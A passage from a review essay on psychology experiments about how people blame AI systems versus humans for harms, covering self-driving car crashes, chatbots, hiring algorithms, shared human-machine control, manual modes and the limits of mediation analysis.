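In five of the six scenarios, participants blamed the computer more than the human driver. Across the scenarios, the computer received extra blame only after a collision, not after a near miss. Participants blamed the human driver more in the sixth scenario, in which the vehicle passes a stopped bus and pedestrians step out from in front of the bus.

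After seeing this result, the researchers suggested an explanation. A driver who sees a stopped bus can guess that passengers have got off and may cross, even before any are visible. The other hazards appeared suddenly, so avoiding them depended on quick reactions, which people expect from a machine. But one odd scenario out of six could have many causes, so the researchers ran a second experiment with 200 participants. They wrote two versions of each of four scenarios, one with a strong hint that someone was about to step into the road and one with a weak hint.

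| Scenario | Strong hint | Weak hint |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian at the kerb | Faces the road, looks both ways and steps out | Faces away from the road, looks both ways and steps backward into it |
| Two people at the kerb | Are quarrelling fiercely before one steps out | Are chatting pleasantly before one steps out |
| Stopped vehicle | Is a bus | Is a lorry |
| Child at the kerb | Waves toward the road before another child runs across | Reads a book before another child runs across |

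Participants blamed the computer more than the human when the hints were weak, but blamed the human more when the hints were strong. The effect was small, explaining about 2% of the variation in blame. If hints affected blame for both drivers equally, a result at least this strong would turn up by chance about 3% of the time. This is reasonable but not overwhelming support for an idea the researchers had stated in advance.

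The bus and lorry versions are the most closely matched pair. In both, the vehicle could have slowed down, and slowing down would have helped equally, so the alternative is equally strong. But a bus brings passengers to mind, which makes "she should have slowed down" more salient than it is with a lorry. It is unclear whether participants thought this way, because the researchers did not ask what they imagined or how foreseeable they found the accident. Participants may instead have thought that the human knew more, which raises blame in the path model regardless of salience.

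The explanation also fits poorly with the results of Franklin and colleagues, who used novel situations. These should have favoured human abilities too, yet participants blamed machines more. Zhang and colleagues reply that "difficulty" covers too many things, such as poor visibility, heavy traffic and unfamiliar events. That may be right, but it can explain almost any pattern unless researchers say beforehand which ability each scenario requires, as Zhang and colleagues did in the second experiment.

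Their data do count against one rival explanation, that people blame machines because they dislike them. Before reading the stories, participants rated their trust in self-driving cars and how likely they were to use one. These ratings barely correlated with how much they blamed the computer (between −0.05 and 0.13). In the second study by Franklin and colleagues, people with more trust in automated vehicles blamed the machine slightly more.

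Prior attitudes did predict how much participants trusted the computer after the incident, with correlations of 0.5 to 0.6. In the bus scenario, participants also trusted the human driver more than the computer, although they did not blame the driver any less. The researchers suggest that people see all self-driving cars as alike, so they judge one car by their opinion of the technology, but judge a human driver by what that driver did.

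### Breaking a rule and keeping it

In *Should AI be allowed to break the law?*, published in 2026 by the same laboratory, Zhang, Marcinkiewicz and colleagues tested a prediction about counterfactuals. They reasoned that people think of machines as rule-followers, so a machine that bends a rule should seem more abnormal than a person who does the same, and people should more readily think "it shouldn't have done that." By the same logic, people should blame a machine less than a person for sticking to a rule when bending it would have helped.

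Participants read nine stories in which something blocks or endangers a vehicle, such as a slow cyclist, a fallen bin or a pedestrian stepping into the road. In the first two experiments, the vehicle crosses the centre line, and another road user then causes a collision or a near miss. In the third, the vehicle stays in its lane.

| Experiment | What the vehicle does | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
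| 1 (129 people) | Crosses a broken line, which is legal | More blame for the machine | More blame for the machine in emergencies, no clear difference otherwise |
| 2 (152 people) | Crosses a solid double line, which is illegal | More blame for the machine | More blame for the machine (4.5 against 3.9 out of 10) |
| 3 (171 people) | Stays in its lane | Less blame for the machine | More blame for the machine |

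Participants blamed the machine more than a person whether it crossed the line or stayed put. This third result is the most damaging to the theory. If people blame a machine for crossing because machines are supposed to follow rules, they should excuse it for staying put. Perhaps participants expected a machine to find some way out of trouble, whatever the rules.

The researchers explained the first two experiments differently. They suggested that in an emergency, crossing a broken line is clearly justified, so people judge how well the vehicle crossed, and they expect more skill from a machine. When crossing is illegal, people judge whether the vehicle should have crossed at all. This explanation fits the ratings, but the researchers proposed it after the experiments, and it does not explain why people blamed the machine more for not crossing.

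These experiments also come close to testing what happens when everyone is given the same alternative. Participants always read what would have happened if the vehicle had made the other choice, and in most cases the machine still received more blame. Every version included this statement, so we can't tell whether it reduced the extra blame. Participants could also have imagined other alternatives, such as a machine that spotted the other car sooner.

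Luck affected blame far more than whether a person or a machine was driving. In the second experiment, average blame was 5.5 after a collision and 2.9 after a near miss, although the vehicle made the same manoeuvre in both cases and had no control over which outcome followed.

### A chatbot and a helpline worker

Outside driving, the extra blame for machines is harder to find. In *Cause and Blame Attribution to AI and Human Agents* (2025), Qiao, Belkin and Lagnado told 298 people about a patient who harmed herself a few hours after using a mental health service that a clinician had recommended. She had talked to either a chatbot or a human helpline worker, whose replies were warm, scripted or uncaring. Participants blamed the two about equally, whatever the level of empathy, although the researchers had expected more blame for the chatbot. But only about 50 people read each version, so the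 study could easily have missed a gap as small as the one in the taxi experiment.

Participants blamed Ben and BeBetter equally but saw them differently. They thought Ben was better able than BeBetter to foresee the harm when he followed a script or seemed uncaring. Since foresight usually increases blame, BeBetter arguably got more blame than its foresight warranted. Participants also blamed an uncaring Ben more than the helpline's founder or the clinician, but they blamed an uncaring BeBetter, its developer and the clinician about equally.

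The study asked participants how likely the harm would have been without each agent. Overall, their answers did not differ between the chatbot and human versions. Participants thought the harm most likely to have happened anyway when the therapist had been warm, presumably because a patient who harms herself after good care must already have been in serious danger.

Participants then explained their ratings in their own words. Counterfactual reasons appeared in 34% of explanations when the therapist was uncaring, 31% when it followed a script and 13% when it was warm. One participant wrote that BeBetter should have recognised the crisis and used more soothing language. Another thought the founder should have trained the software better, and a third wanted the clinician to have researched the service first. So people can imagine the software itself acting better, as well as the engineer or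 clinician. But Qiao and colleagues compared these percentages across levels of empathy rather than between the chatbot and Ben, so the results don't show whether people imagine different alternatives for a machine. The explanations also came after the ratings, so some may be later justifications.

### Prejudice and deliberate choices

People react less strongly to a machine than to a person when the wrong depends on a bad motive. In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination* (2022), Bigman, Wilson and colleagues ran eight studies about hiring decisions that discriminated by gender. Participants felt less outrage when an algorithm discriminated than when a person did. This was true even of technology workers in Norway who said they knew a lot about AI. Participants were also less likely to find the company legally liable when an algorithm discriminated,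 and they gave the company less credit when an algorithm reduced inequality than when employees did.

Bigman and colleagues had predicted the deficit because machines seem to lack the motivation to be prejudiced. One of their results supports this explanation. People were more outraged when male programmers at a company with a reputation for sexism had written the algorithm, which suggested a human motive. Imagined alternatives seem less important here, since it is as easy to imagine an algorithm choosing fairly as a manager doing so. However, people can judge that someone deserves criticism without feeling outraged.

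Researchers often discuss moral dilemmas alongside accidents, but a deliberate choice is not an error. In a 2015 experiment by Malle and colleagues, a person or a robot had to decide whether to sacrifice one life to save four. According to the summary in *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2023), participants found the sacrifice more permissible for the robot. They blamed the human considerably more for acting than for holding back, but blamed the robot almost as much for holding back as for acting. An agent in such a story knows what will follow from each option, so participants are judging its priorities rather than its competence.

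Even these results depend on the dilemma. In the first experiment by Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 195 students blamed an AI program more than a railway worker (44 versus 32 out of 100), whether or not the agent diverted a runaway trolley toward one person to save five. When saving the five meant pushing someone off a footbridge, blame depended on what the agent did but not on whether it was human.

### Minds, and refusing to blame software at all

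In *Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021), Stuart and Kneer start from the legal idea that guilt requires a guilty mind, most clearly one that wants to cause harm and knows that it will. They predicted that people would blame humans most, corporations less and AI least, and would doubt that an AI "really" knows what it is doing. If they are right, how people perceive an AI's mind could explain why they judge software leniently, even if they imagine the same alternatives for software and humans.

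Joo tested whether seeing more mind in an AI increases blame. In the second of three studies in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, 163 people read about an AI that gave high-status people priority for vaccines or censored important news. Some read that the AI was a tall 30-year-old man who liked hiking and had a dog. They blamed the AI more, with an average rating of 3.0 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 2.4 among participants who didn't read this description. These details gave the AI no new way to avoid doing harm, so the study comes close to changing perceived mind while keeping the possible actions the same. It falls short because the description also led participants to credit the AI with more ability to plan and decide.

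A third study, with 101 people, found a similar but less certain effect. Participants divided responsibility among several parties, giving the AI 10% when it had a name and personality and 6% when it did not. Joo tested only for an increase, and the result would have missed the usual threshold for reliability in a test that allowed for changes in either direction. The AI's share stayed small throughout. In the first study, 180 people judged cases based on real incidents and on average assigned 8% to the AI, 40% to the programmers and 35% to the company.

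Joo did not compare the AI with a human who did the same thing, but the results bear on studies that did. If people blame an agent more when they see more mind in it, mind perception can explain why they sometimes blame machines less than humans. It cannot easily explain the extra blame for cars, unless people see more mind in a car than in its driver.

Some people refuse on principle to blame software. In *Blaming Humans and Machines*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023) asked 1,153 people about software that rejected a job applicant or gave a patient low priority in an emergency room. When the software gave a discriminatory reason, such as the applicant being a woman, participants put more blame on its developer and the organisation using it, but hardly any more on the software itself.

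The researchers also read participants' explanations, 993 of which were usable. Of the participants who wrote them, 174 rejected the idea of blaming a machine and gave the software almost no blame. Another 417 participants emphasised the machine's part in the decision and blamed it about as much as they blamed the humans. A statistical model captured 44% of the variation in blame for the software when it included the explanations and 3% when it didn't. Most of its predictive power came from participants' stance on blaming machines and the roles they gave to programming and human oversight. This result is partly circular, since participants were explaining the same ratings that the model predicted.

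Lima and colleagues had no human decision-maker for comparison either, but their finding affects how to interpret an average. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of 100 participants refuse to blame the software in the wet-road crash and give it 0, while the other 80 give it 70, for an average of 56. If everyone in the other group gives the woman 60, the researchers will report less blame for the software, even though four out of five participants blamed it more than anyone blamed her. When researchers publish only averages and find a small difference or none, readers can therefore miss two opposite attitudes among the participants.

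### Direction and mechanism

People did not consistently blame machines more or less than humans in these experiments. For car accidents, they usually blamed the machine slightly more. One possible reason for the variation is that people judge humans mainly by their intentions and machines mainly by outcomes, as they did in earlier research that Qiao and colleagues cite. Someone who judges this way would partly excuse a driver who meant no harm, but not a car, and would condemn a prejudiced manager more than a prejudiced algorithm. This would also explain why people gave the computer extra blame only after a collision in the first experiment with the bus. However, the 2026 experiments did not repeat that pattern, and Qiao and colleagues also cite a study of air crashes in which people blamed humans more than AI.

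Whether people blame the machine or the person more may also change over time. Joo collected data in early 2022, and Zhang and colleagues submitted the bus experiments that April, months before the release of ChatGPT. If people blame a driver for failing to do what they think it can do, the bus result depends on people believing that software cannot predict what passengers will do. People who now think it can should blame the software more for hitting a passenger. In the 2026 experiments, people still blamed machines more in most conditions, but those experiments did not vary the hints that reversed the earlier result.

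Researchers cannot use this design alone to find out why blame differs, because replacing a woman with software changes many things at once: how much skill and mind people see in the driver, who else they can blame, and which alternatives they imagine. A larger sample would measure the combined effect more precisely but would not separate its parts. To isolate the effect of imagined alternatives, researchers would have to find out what participants imagined, or keep the driver the same and change the alternative.

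## Experiments in which a person and a machine share the task

Suppose the woman and the software in the wet-road crash are in the same car. The software drives, the woman is supposed to watch the road and take over if it makes a mistake, and neither brakes in time. This is shared control, in which a person and a machine can both act on the same task. Someone who hears about the crash can imagine it being avoided if either the woman or the software had acted differently, and can compare the two alternatives directly.

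### Two drivers in one car

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) ran the best-known experiments on shared control, reported in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*. They collected their data between 2016 and 2019. In their stories, a car with two drivers kills a pedestrian. The primary driver drives, and the secondary driver monitors the primary driver and steps in to correct mistakes. Either can be a person or a machine. In Tesla's Autopilot, the machine is the primary driver and the person is the secondary one, while Toyota's Guardian reverses these roles.

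In some stories, only the secondary driver makes a mistake, by steering a car that was on a safe course into the pedestrian. In others, both drivers do, because the primary driver heads for the pedestrian and the secondary driver fails to swerve. In the first three studies, participants rated each driver's blame and causal responsibility from 0 to 100, and the researchers analysed the two ratings together. In the last two, participants rated only blame.

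When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver far more than the other. In a study with 786 people, making the mistake added 64 points to a driver's rating, and whether the driver was a person or a machine made no reliable difference. When both drivers made a mistake, participants rated the person higher than the machine in all five studies.

| Study | People who judged two-driver cars | What was different about it | Extra points for the person when both erred |
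|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (2017) | 786 | Included cars with two human or two machine drivers | 16.9 |
| 2 (2017) | 382 | Compared shared control with a single driver | 17.5 |
| 3 (2016) | 389 | Drivers had to choose between hitting one person and hitting five | 3.6 |
| 4 (2019) | 375 | Stories looked like newspaper articles | 10.7 |
| 5 (2019) | 2,000 | Same articles, nationally representative US sample | 2.6 |

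Studies 4 and 5 used the same materials two months apart, so the smaller gap in Study 5 probably reflects who took part. Study 4 recruited people who do small online jobs for pay, and they may react more strongly than Americans in general. A gap of 2.6 points is smaller than the 4.2-point gap in the experiment by Stojilović and colleagues, where a self-driving car initially received more blame than a taxi driver. Still, the direction was fairly consistent in Study 5, where 33 of the 40 demographic groups that Awad and colleagues examined blamed the person more.

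The gap seems to arise because people blame the machine less when a human is involved. In Study 1, a machine primary driver scored 57 if a person was supposed to monitor it, and a machine secondary driver scored 53 if a person was driving. When machines filled both roles, the machine scored 68, although the car did the same thing. Participants rated each driver on a separate scale, so blaming the person more did not require blaming the machine less. But participants may have thought of the two machines as one machine that failed twice, which would raise its score for a different reason.

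Studies disagree on whether people judge a lone mistake the same way when a machine makes it as when a person does. In experiments on partly automated cars described by the Society for Risk Analysis, participants assigned more blame when the automation caused a crash than when the driver did, and thought the victim should receive more compensation. Peng Liu, who led the research, suggested that crashes caused by automation provoke stronger negative emotions.

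### Why the less expected failure does not get more blame

When both drivers err in these stories, either could have saved the pedestrian, so the crash required both failures. By the formula of Icard and colleagues, someone who thinks software misses pedestrians less often than people do should then see the software's failure as the greater cause. Participants instead saw the human's failure as the greater cause.

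Participants may not have expected the software to be more reliable. When Awad and colleagues asked how competent each driver was, participants rated the person and the machine similarly, whether or not they had read about the crash. If equal competence means equal expected failure rates, the formula predicts no gap between the two. It would then no longer predict a gap in the opposite direction from the one observed, but it still would not explain the 17-point difference.

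The formula could still work if people found the person's failure more abnormal in another sense, as a breach of a human driver's duty to prevent accidents. An experiment in *When both human and machine drivers make mistakes* (Zhai, Gao and colleagues, 2023) supports this. Participants read about a crash caused by both a distracted person and a faulty driving system. They held a test driver, whose job is to supervise the system, more responsible than the manufacturer, but divided responsibility equally between the manufacturer and an ordinary driver.

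However, a duty to supervise cannot fully explain the earlier results, because participants also blamed the person more when the person was driving and the machine was supposed to supervise. If the extra blame came from the duty to supervise, the machine should have received it in that case. Duty could explain both results only if people believed that humans have a stronger duty than machines in either role.

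Alternatively, people may find it easier to imagine a person acting differently, such as a driver deciding to stop, than a program producing a different output. Byrne's review showed that people tend to imagine alternatives to events that someone could control. Awad and colleagues mention a similar idea from legal philosophy, that people prefer to explain an event by a voluntary act than by a physical cause. They leave open whether people see a driving program as an agent, a physical cause or something in between.

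Another of Byrne's fault lines, that people often imagine undoing the most recent event, did not show up clearly. It implies that people should blame the secondary driver more, since that driver had the last chance to save the pedestrian. Yet when both drivers erred, acting last changed a driver's rating by less than 2 points in four of the studies and lowered it by nearly 7 in the other. If imagined alternatives explain the extra blame for humans, it is more likely because humans seem to have control than because they acted last.

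### Drivers who could hardly have stopped

The woman in the shared car may have had little chance of preventing the crash. People struggle to keep paying attention when they supervise a reliable machine for a long time, and they need time to understand the situation before they can take over. In the path model, an observer who understands this should blame her less, because she had less capacity to prevent the harm.

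Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid*, tested this with 250 people. In their stories, a car drives itself without trouble for a long time, then meets a situation it can't handle and asks the driver to take over immediately. The driver fails to do so, and the car crashes. Each participant read one of five versions:

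- The driver was paying full attention.
- The driver spent a few seconds looking for a podcast.
- The driver's mind wandered to dinner for a few seconds.
- The driver spent a few minutes reading the news.
- The driver was absorbed in a daydream about a holiday.

On a 100-point scale, participants rated distracted drivers' awareness of the situation about 31 points lower than attentive drivers'. The less aware a driver seemed, the less able they thought the driver was to take control. But seeing the driver as less able did not lead them to hold the driver less responsible. In the researchers' statistical model, participants assigned the driver 65 points more responsibility than the car and 56 more than the manufacturer. They assigned most of the responsibility even to an attentive driver, and distraction added only about 10 points.

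People may have blamed the distracted drivers for an earlier choice, because they could imagine a driver avoiding the crash by keeping her eyes on the road, even if she could do little by the time the car signaled for help. That would explain why participants blamed drivers who chose to listen to a podcast, but not why they gave about as much blame to drivers whose minds simply wandered. Zhai and colleagues similarly found that it made no significant difference whether a driver had become bored and inattentive or had actively done something distracting.

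The very large gap between the driver and the car may also reflect how this failure happened. The car detected a problem and asked for help, so participants may have thought it had done what it should. In the stories by Awad and colleagues, the machine made the wrong choice without warning. Beckers and colleagues also asked about responsibility in a broad sense that included legal duties and the driver's role, so participants could have been reporting what drivers are required to do rather than how much moral criticism they deserve.

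### The power to step in

People take a human's control into account when comparing different roles. In *Human and machine drivers* (Zhai, Wang and Liu, 2023), 1,657 people in China and South Korea read about crashes in which the human was a supervisor, a backup driver or a passenger. They held the human less responsible when the car was more automated. A mediation analysis suggested that this was partly because the human seemed to have less control. In studies of cars and robot soldiers, McManus, Mesick and Rutchick found that as people became less involved in a harm, participants shifted blame toward manufacturers and technology executives.

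The type of supervision seems to matter less than whether there is any. *In the loop, out of sync* (2026) describes an experiment with 260 people about an AI that wrongly gives a hospital patient low priority, and the patient then dies. In one version a nurse had to authorise the AI's decisions, in another the nurse could intervene when necessary, and in the third the nurse had no control once the system was running. Participants held the nurse about equally responsible in the first two versions and much less responsible in the third, a difference of more than 1.39 standard deviations.

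Participants rated the AI about the same in all three versions. This conflicts with the finding that people blame a machine less when a human shares control. But the hospital stories always mentioned the IT staff who designed the system and the board that commissioned it, so participants had other humans to hold responsible even when the nurse was not involved. In the car stories, adding a human driver may have given participants the first person they could hold responsible.

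Having an alternative also affects how responsible people feel for their own decisions. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. The screen always showed six possible actions, but an AI system could grey some out, leaving each participant with six, four, two or one to choose from. In the last emergency, every action led to a crash. Participants with only one available action felt less responsible than the others, but having two, four or six made no significant difference.

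The other options in that last emergency would not have saved the drone, so they had no strength as alternatives. Participants could still think "if only I had chosen differently", because some of the options looked plausible. This suggests that people can feel responsible because they had a choice, even if it made no difference. But participants gave their ratings at the end of the task, so earlier rounds, in which choices did matter, may have influenced those ratings.

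Together, these experiments suggest that observers care more about whether a human had the power to step in than about whether the human could realistically have used it. Someone driving an ordinary car is usually alert enough to brake, so this shortcut would work well for judging them, but it works poorly for judging someone whom hours of reliable automation have made inattentive.

### Passengers who had no control at all

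People sometimes hold a person responsible for harm even when that person had no power to step in. *Not in Control, but Liable?* reports seven experiments in which 2,668 participants judged either the owner of a private driverless car, a passenger in a driverless taxi or a passenger in an ordinary taxi. None of the three controlled the vehicle, and a pedestrian suffered the same injury in every case. Participants held both users of driverless cars more responsible than the passenger in the ordinary taxi.

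The researchers traced this to the foresight participants expected of such users, not to a belief that these users had more control over the driving. The difference appeared among both Chinese and South Korean participants, whether they imagined being the user or judged someone else, and whether or not the user was in the car. A user outside the car cannot grab the wheel, so people imagining how that user could have prevented the crash would naturally imagine the user never sending the car out.

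The difference may also arise because an ordinary taxi has a human driver, who can take the blame in the passenger's place. When there is no driver, people who want to hold a human responsible must blame someone else, and the passenger may be the only other person in the story. Researchers could separate this explanation from foresight by comparing driverless taxis that have an excellent safety record with ones known to be dangerous. If foresight matters, a passenger should seem more responsible for choosing a dangerous taxi, even though neither kind has a driver.

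### Assistants that only give advice

Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, asked 746 people about a driver who controlled the car and had an AI assistant that either spoke or made the steering wheel vibrate. The assistant was switched on or off, and the driver either crashed or avoided a crash. Participants rated the driver's and the assistant's responsibility on a scale from −100 to 100.

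| Change when the assistant was on rather than off | Crash | Crash avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Driver's responsibility | −28 | −43 |
| Assistant's responsibility | +47 | +137 |

After a crash, participants still rated the driver 68 points more responsible than the active assistant. When the driver avoided a crash, they rated the two about equally responsible. They rated the active assistant 86 points higher for an avoided crash than for a crash, but rated the driver about the same in both cases. Whether the assistant spoke or vibrated made no difference, which counts against the idea that a human-like voice makes a machine seem more responsible.

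Counterfactual thinking could produce this asymmetry. If a warning helps a driver avoid a crash, someone who imagines the same drive without the warning will picture a crash, so the warning seems to have made the difference. If the driver crashes despite the warning, the imagined drive without it may well end in a crash too. Longin and colleagues consider other explanations, including a known tendency to see human advisers as having more control over good outcomes than bad ones. They also asked participants whether the driver and the assistant could have acted differently, but they analysed these answers separately from the responsibility ratings, so the study does not show whether one explains the other.

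In a follow-up with 194 people, the researchers used the same crash stories but removed the AI label from the assistant. Participants did not rate this ordinary tool as more responsible when it was on than when it was off. The researchers concluded that people share responsibility with a device only if it involves AI, even though participants in the main study had also described the AI assistant as a tool. The result for the driver is less clear than the result for the device. The driver's rating fell by 17 points when the ordinary tool was on, compared with 28 points when the AI was on, but in their main test the researchers could not reliably distinguish the smaller drop from no change.

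People may shift slightly less responsibility to an AI adviser than to a human one. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), participants divided responsibility between someone who followed selfish advice and the adviser, on a scale where 50 meant an equal split and higher numbers meant more for the adviser. Human advisers averaged 37.8 and AI advisers 35.7. But participants punished people equally whether they had followed a human or an AI.

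### An AI as a colleague

In most of the driving experiments, the person and the machine have different jobs. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) instead used stories about two coworkers who process bank loans together. In each story, an investigation finds that the team discriminated against applicants, lent people more than they could repay or made a filing error, but not which member was at fault. One member was always a person, and the other was either a second person or an AI.

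Participants used a slider to divide responsibility between the two members, from 0 (the first person had none) to 100 (that person had all of it). Some imagined being that person, and others judged an employee.

| Study | Whom participants judged | Share when paired with an AI | Share when paired with a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (302 people) | Themselves | 47.8 | 40.8 |
| 2 (602 people) | An employee, after a serious or minor error | About 65 | 51–54 |
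| 3 (296 people) | Themselves | 58.9 | 48.5 |
| 4 (601 people) | An employee | 64.1 | 55.1 |
| 4 (same people, other half) | Themselves | 55.6 | 45.3 |

Replacing the human colleague with an AI raised the person's share of the blame in every study, by between 7 and about 14 points. This happened even when participants were assigning blame to themselves, although people usually like to shift blame onto others. In Study 1, participants blamed an AI colleague less than a human one, but those paired with an AI still gave themselves slightly less than half of the blame.

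Nyilasy and colleagues thought that people see an AI as less free to make its own decisions. In Study 2, participants rated the employee as considerably more autonomous than an AI colleague, and this difference accounted for 5.3 points of the 12.2-point average increase in responsibility. Study 4 tested mind perception instead. Participants saw much less mind in the AI than in a human colleague (about 3.6 out of 7, compared with 4.6 to 5.0), but these scores did not predict how they divided responsibility.

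The researchers concluded that perceived autonomy, and not mind perception, explains the effect. But they measured the two in different groups of people, so they never tested them against each other. Participants rated autonomy by moving a slider between the two team members, as they had just done for responsibility, but rated the mind of only one member, on a different scale. Using the same format for autonomy and responsibility is likely to make those answers more similar whatever people think, which gives autonomy an advantage in the comparison. The researchers did not register their predictions in advance.

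Still, the result matters for the counterfactual explanation, because an autonomous agent can choose among alternatives. If people think that the AI had to follow its instructions but the employee could have questioned or overruled the AI, they can easily imagine the employee preventing the discrimination. But autonomy accounted for less than half of the effect, and participants who rated a colleague as autonomous may have been thinking about workplace authority rather than specific actions the colleague could have taken.

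### When the machine acts on its own

If people blame a machine less because it seems to be under human control, they should stop doing so when it acts independently. Three studies by Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, fit this prediction. The 628 participants answered questions about cases from driving, medicine and the military in which a person and a machine each acted autonomously and neither supervised the other. Participants blamed a person or machine that had violated a norm more than one that had not, and the size of this difference did not depend on which of the two they were judging.

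In the third study by Meier and colleagues, participants who put more blame on one agent put less on the other. Gill and colleagues found a different pattern in causal judgements, where one agent's violation of a norm made the other's violation seem like more of a cause. People may divide blame between agents even if they do not divide causation that way.

These studies are good evidence against a general rule that people excuse machines whenever a human is also involved, but weaker evidence that people treat machines and humans exactly alike. The studies averaged about 200 participants each, so the researchers could easily have missed a difference as small as the 2.6 points in the nationally representative sample.

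People may even partly excuse the human when the machine is highly independent. In *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (Kneer and Christen, 2023), 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany read about a general who sends out an aircraft whose pilot bombs surrendering soldiers. The pilot was either an experienced human or an AI system "fully capable of taking its own decisions". Participants were quite willing to hold the AI morally responsible, and they partly excused humans who worked with it. The bombing was a deliberate war crime rather than a mistake, so the study may not tell us much about accidents.

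### How sharing control could reverse the direction

In most experiments with one driver, people blamed a machine slightly more than a human. When a human and a machine shared the driving and both made a mistake, people blamed the human more. Both results could be right if adding a second driver changes the alternatives that people imagine.

When the software drives alone, the obvious way to imagine the crash being avoided is for the software to work perfectly. When the woman is supervising, it is easier to imagine her grabbing the wheel. People then shift their attention from the software's mistake to hers, and blame the software less even though it made the same mistake. If the software and the woman each drive their own car, she has no special power to correct the software, so people no longer imagine her doing so. They judge each by its own behaviour, as they did in the studies by Meier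 and colleagues.

The reversal could also come from the way researchers ask the question. In a single-agent comparison, a participant who sees only the software may give it 70 points because it was defective, and another who sees only the woman may give her 65 because she was careless. Neither has to decide whether a defective program deserves as much criticism as a careless person. A participant who rates both on the same page has to make that decision, and may give the woman 70 and the software 50 to show that only she can really be at fault. The order then reverses without anyone imagining a different alternative.

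Researchers could separate these explanations by telling all participants about the shared car but asking half to rate only the software. If those participants still assign the software little blame, the presence of a supervisor matters and not just the side-by-side rating. Researchers could then vary whether the woman's controls worked. If people excuse the software because they can imagine her taking over, they should blame it more when told that the steering wheel and brakes were disconnected. If they excuse it because they think only humans deserve blame, they should respond to the same information by blaming her less, without blaming the software more.

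## Experiments that measure or change which alternatives people consider

Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues (2024), in *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes*, ran experiments similar to the proposed one in which the woman's controls are disconnected. In their stories, an AI system working for a person makes a harmful mistake. The system either has or lacks a manual mode, which lets the person take control.

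### A car with or without a manual mode

In the first study summarized in *The Illusion of Control* (Dinerstein, 2024), 97 Americans chose between two self-driving cars that were identical except that one had a manual mode and cost 10% more. Most wanted the manual mode, even though they were told to assume that self-driving cars had a better safety record than human drivers, arrived sooner and suffered less wear.

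In the next study, 136 Norwegians read about someone who owns a fully autonomous car in 2035. The car is safer than a human driver, but it swerves into traffic and hits another car, severely hurting both drivers. Half the participants read that the car could only drive itself. The others read that it also had a manual mode, but the owner had chosen to let the car drive. Participants rated the owner's moral responsibility, how much criticism and punishment the owner deserved, how angry they felt, and how liable the owner and the manufacturer should be.

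Participants condemned the owner more when the car had a manual mode. They held the manufacturer more liable than the owner overall, but less so if there was a manual mode. The results were the same among participants who owned partly self-driving cars, so inexperience with the technology probably doesn't explain them.

Three more studies tested the same question in settings other than driving. In one, a robot surgeon mistakes a healthy artery for a tumour and the patient dies. In another, an AI radiologist mistakes an early tumour for healthy tissue, and the patient later dies. In the third, a financial planner leaves a widow's account to a stock-picking AI, which puts all her money into a company that goes bankrupt hours later. In all three, participants blamed the human more, and held the manufacturer or hospital less liable, when the system had a manual mode.

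Arnestad and colleagues concluded that a manual mode also reduces blame for the AI itself. The counterfactual explanation predicts this result, which counts against the idea that people excuse machines only because they think humans alone can deserve blame.

However, a manual mode changes more than what people imagine. It gives the owner a real option to drive, and perhaps a duty to use it. An owner who lets the car drive anyway is also answerable for that choice, which the owner of a car without a manual mode never had. So even if the manual mode makes "if only the owner had been driving" come to mind more readily, observers who blame that owner more may simply be responding to the difference in control.

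Arnestad and colleagues argue that real control can't be the whole explanation, since people blame humans more even when those humans lack the time or ability to take over. Beckers and colleagues described drivers in the same position, who had to take over at once. But participants who read a few sentences about a swerving car may assume that the owner had more time than a real owner would have.

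### A safer AI, and the trip that went wrong

The last study, with 454 Americans, was about a fully autonomous car that injures a child by mistake. The researchers again varied whether the car had a manual mode. They also told some participants that the AI was as likely as a human to make a mistake, and others that it was less likely.

This time they measured two judgements that might link the manual mode to blame. The first was perceived causation, or how far participants thought the human caused the accident. The second, which they called counterfactual cognition, was how far participants thought the human could have changed the outcome by acting differently. Dinerstein illustrates the difference with a drunk driver, who causes a crash by driving and could have avoided it by calling a taxi. The manual mode raised both judgements, and participants who gave higher ratings on either one blamed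 the human more.

Participants still held the human responsible when the AI was the safer driver, even though taking over from a safer driver makes a crash more likely. They were judging a trip they already knew had ended badly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the AI crashes on 1 trip in 10,000 and a human on 2, and that they tend to crash on different trips. Choosing manual mode would double the risk, but on the one trip when the AI did crash, a human driver would almost certainly have arrived safely. "If only the owner had been driving" is therefore a strong alternative after the crash, even though driving manually would have been the riskier choice beforehand. A participant can be right that the owner would have avoided this accident but still be unfair in blaming the owner for trusting the safer driver.

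### How a mediation analysis works, and where it can fail

To test whether the effect of the manual mode ran through these two judgements, Arnestad and colleagues used a mediation analysis. Such an analysis multiplies two numbers. Suppose that the manual mode raises participants' scores for counterfactual thoughts by 2 points. Suppose also that, among people who read the same version of the story, each extra point on that score goes with 0.3 extra points of blame. The indirect effect is then 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 points. If the manual mode raises blame by 0.8 points in total, the analysis attributes three quarters of the increase to counterfactual thoughts. (These numbers are invented too.)

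The first number is trustworthy because participants were randomly assigned to read about a manual mode or not, but the second is not, because nobody assigned them to have counterfactual thoughts. Whatever led them to have those thoughts might also have led them to blame the owner. Some people are strict and give high scores to every question about fault. Others may have felt angry at the owner first and then agreed that he could have acted differently, as Alicke's theory predicts. In that case, blame produces the thoughts. An analysis with blame as the mediator and the thoughts as the outcome could well give a significant result too, since a correlation doesn't show which variable caused the other.

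In a mediation analysis, the effect of one judgement can also look like the effect of another. In the driverless taxi experiments in *Not in Control, but Liable?*, people held users responsible because they expected users to foresee harm. Arnestad and colleagues tested two possible mediators, but not foresight. If people expect more foresight from an owner whose car has a manual mode, and those who expect foresight also imagine the owner acting differently, the effect of foresight will look like an effect of counterfactual thoughts.

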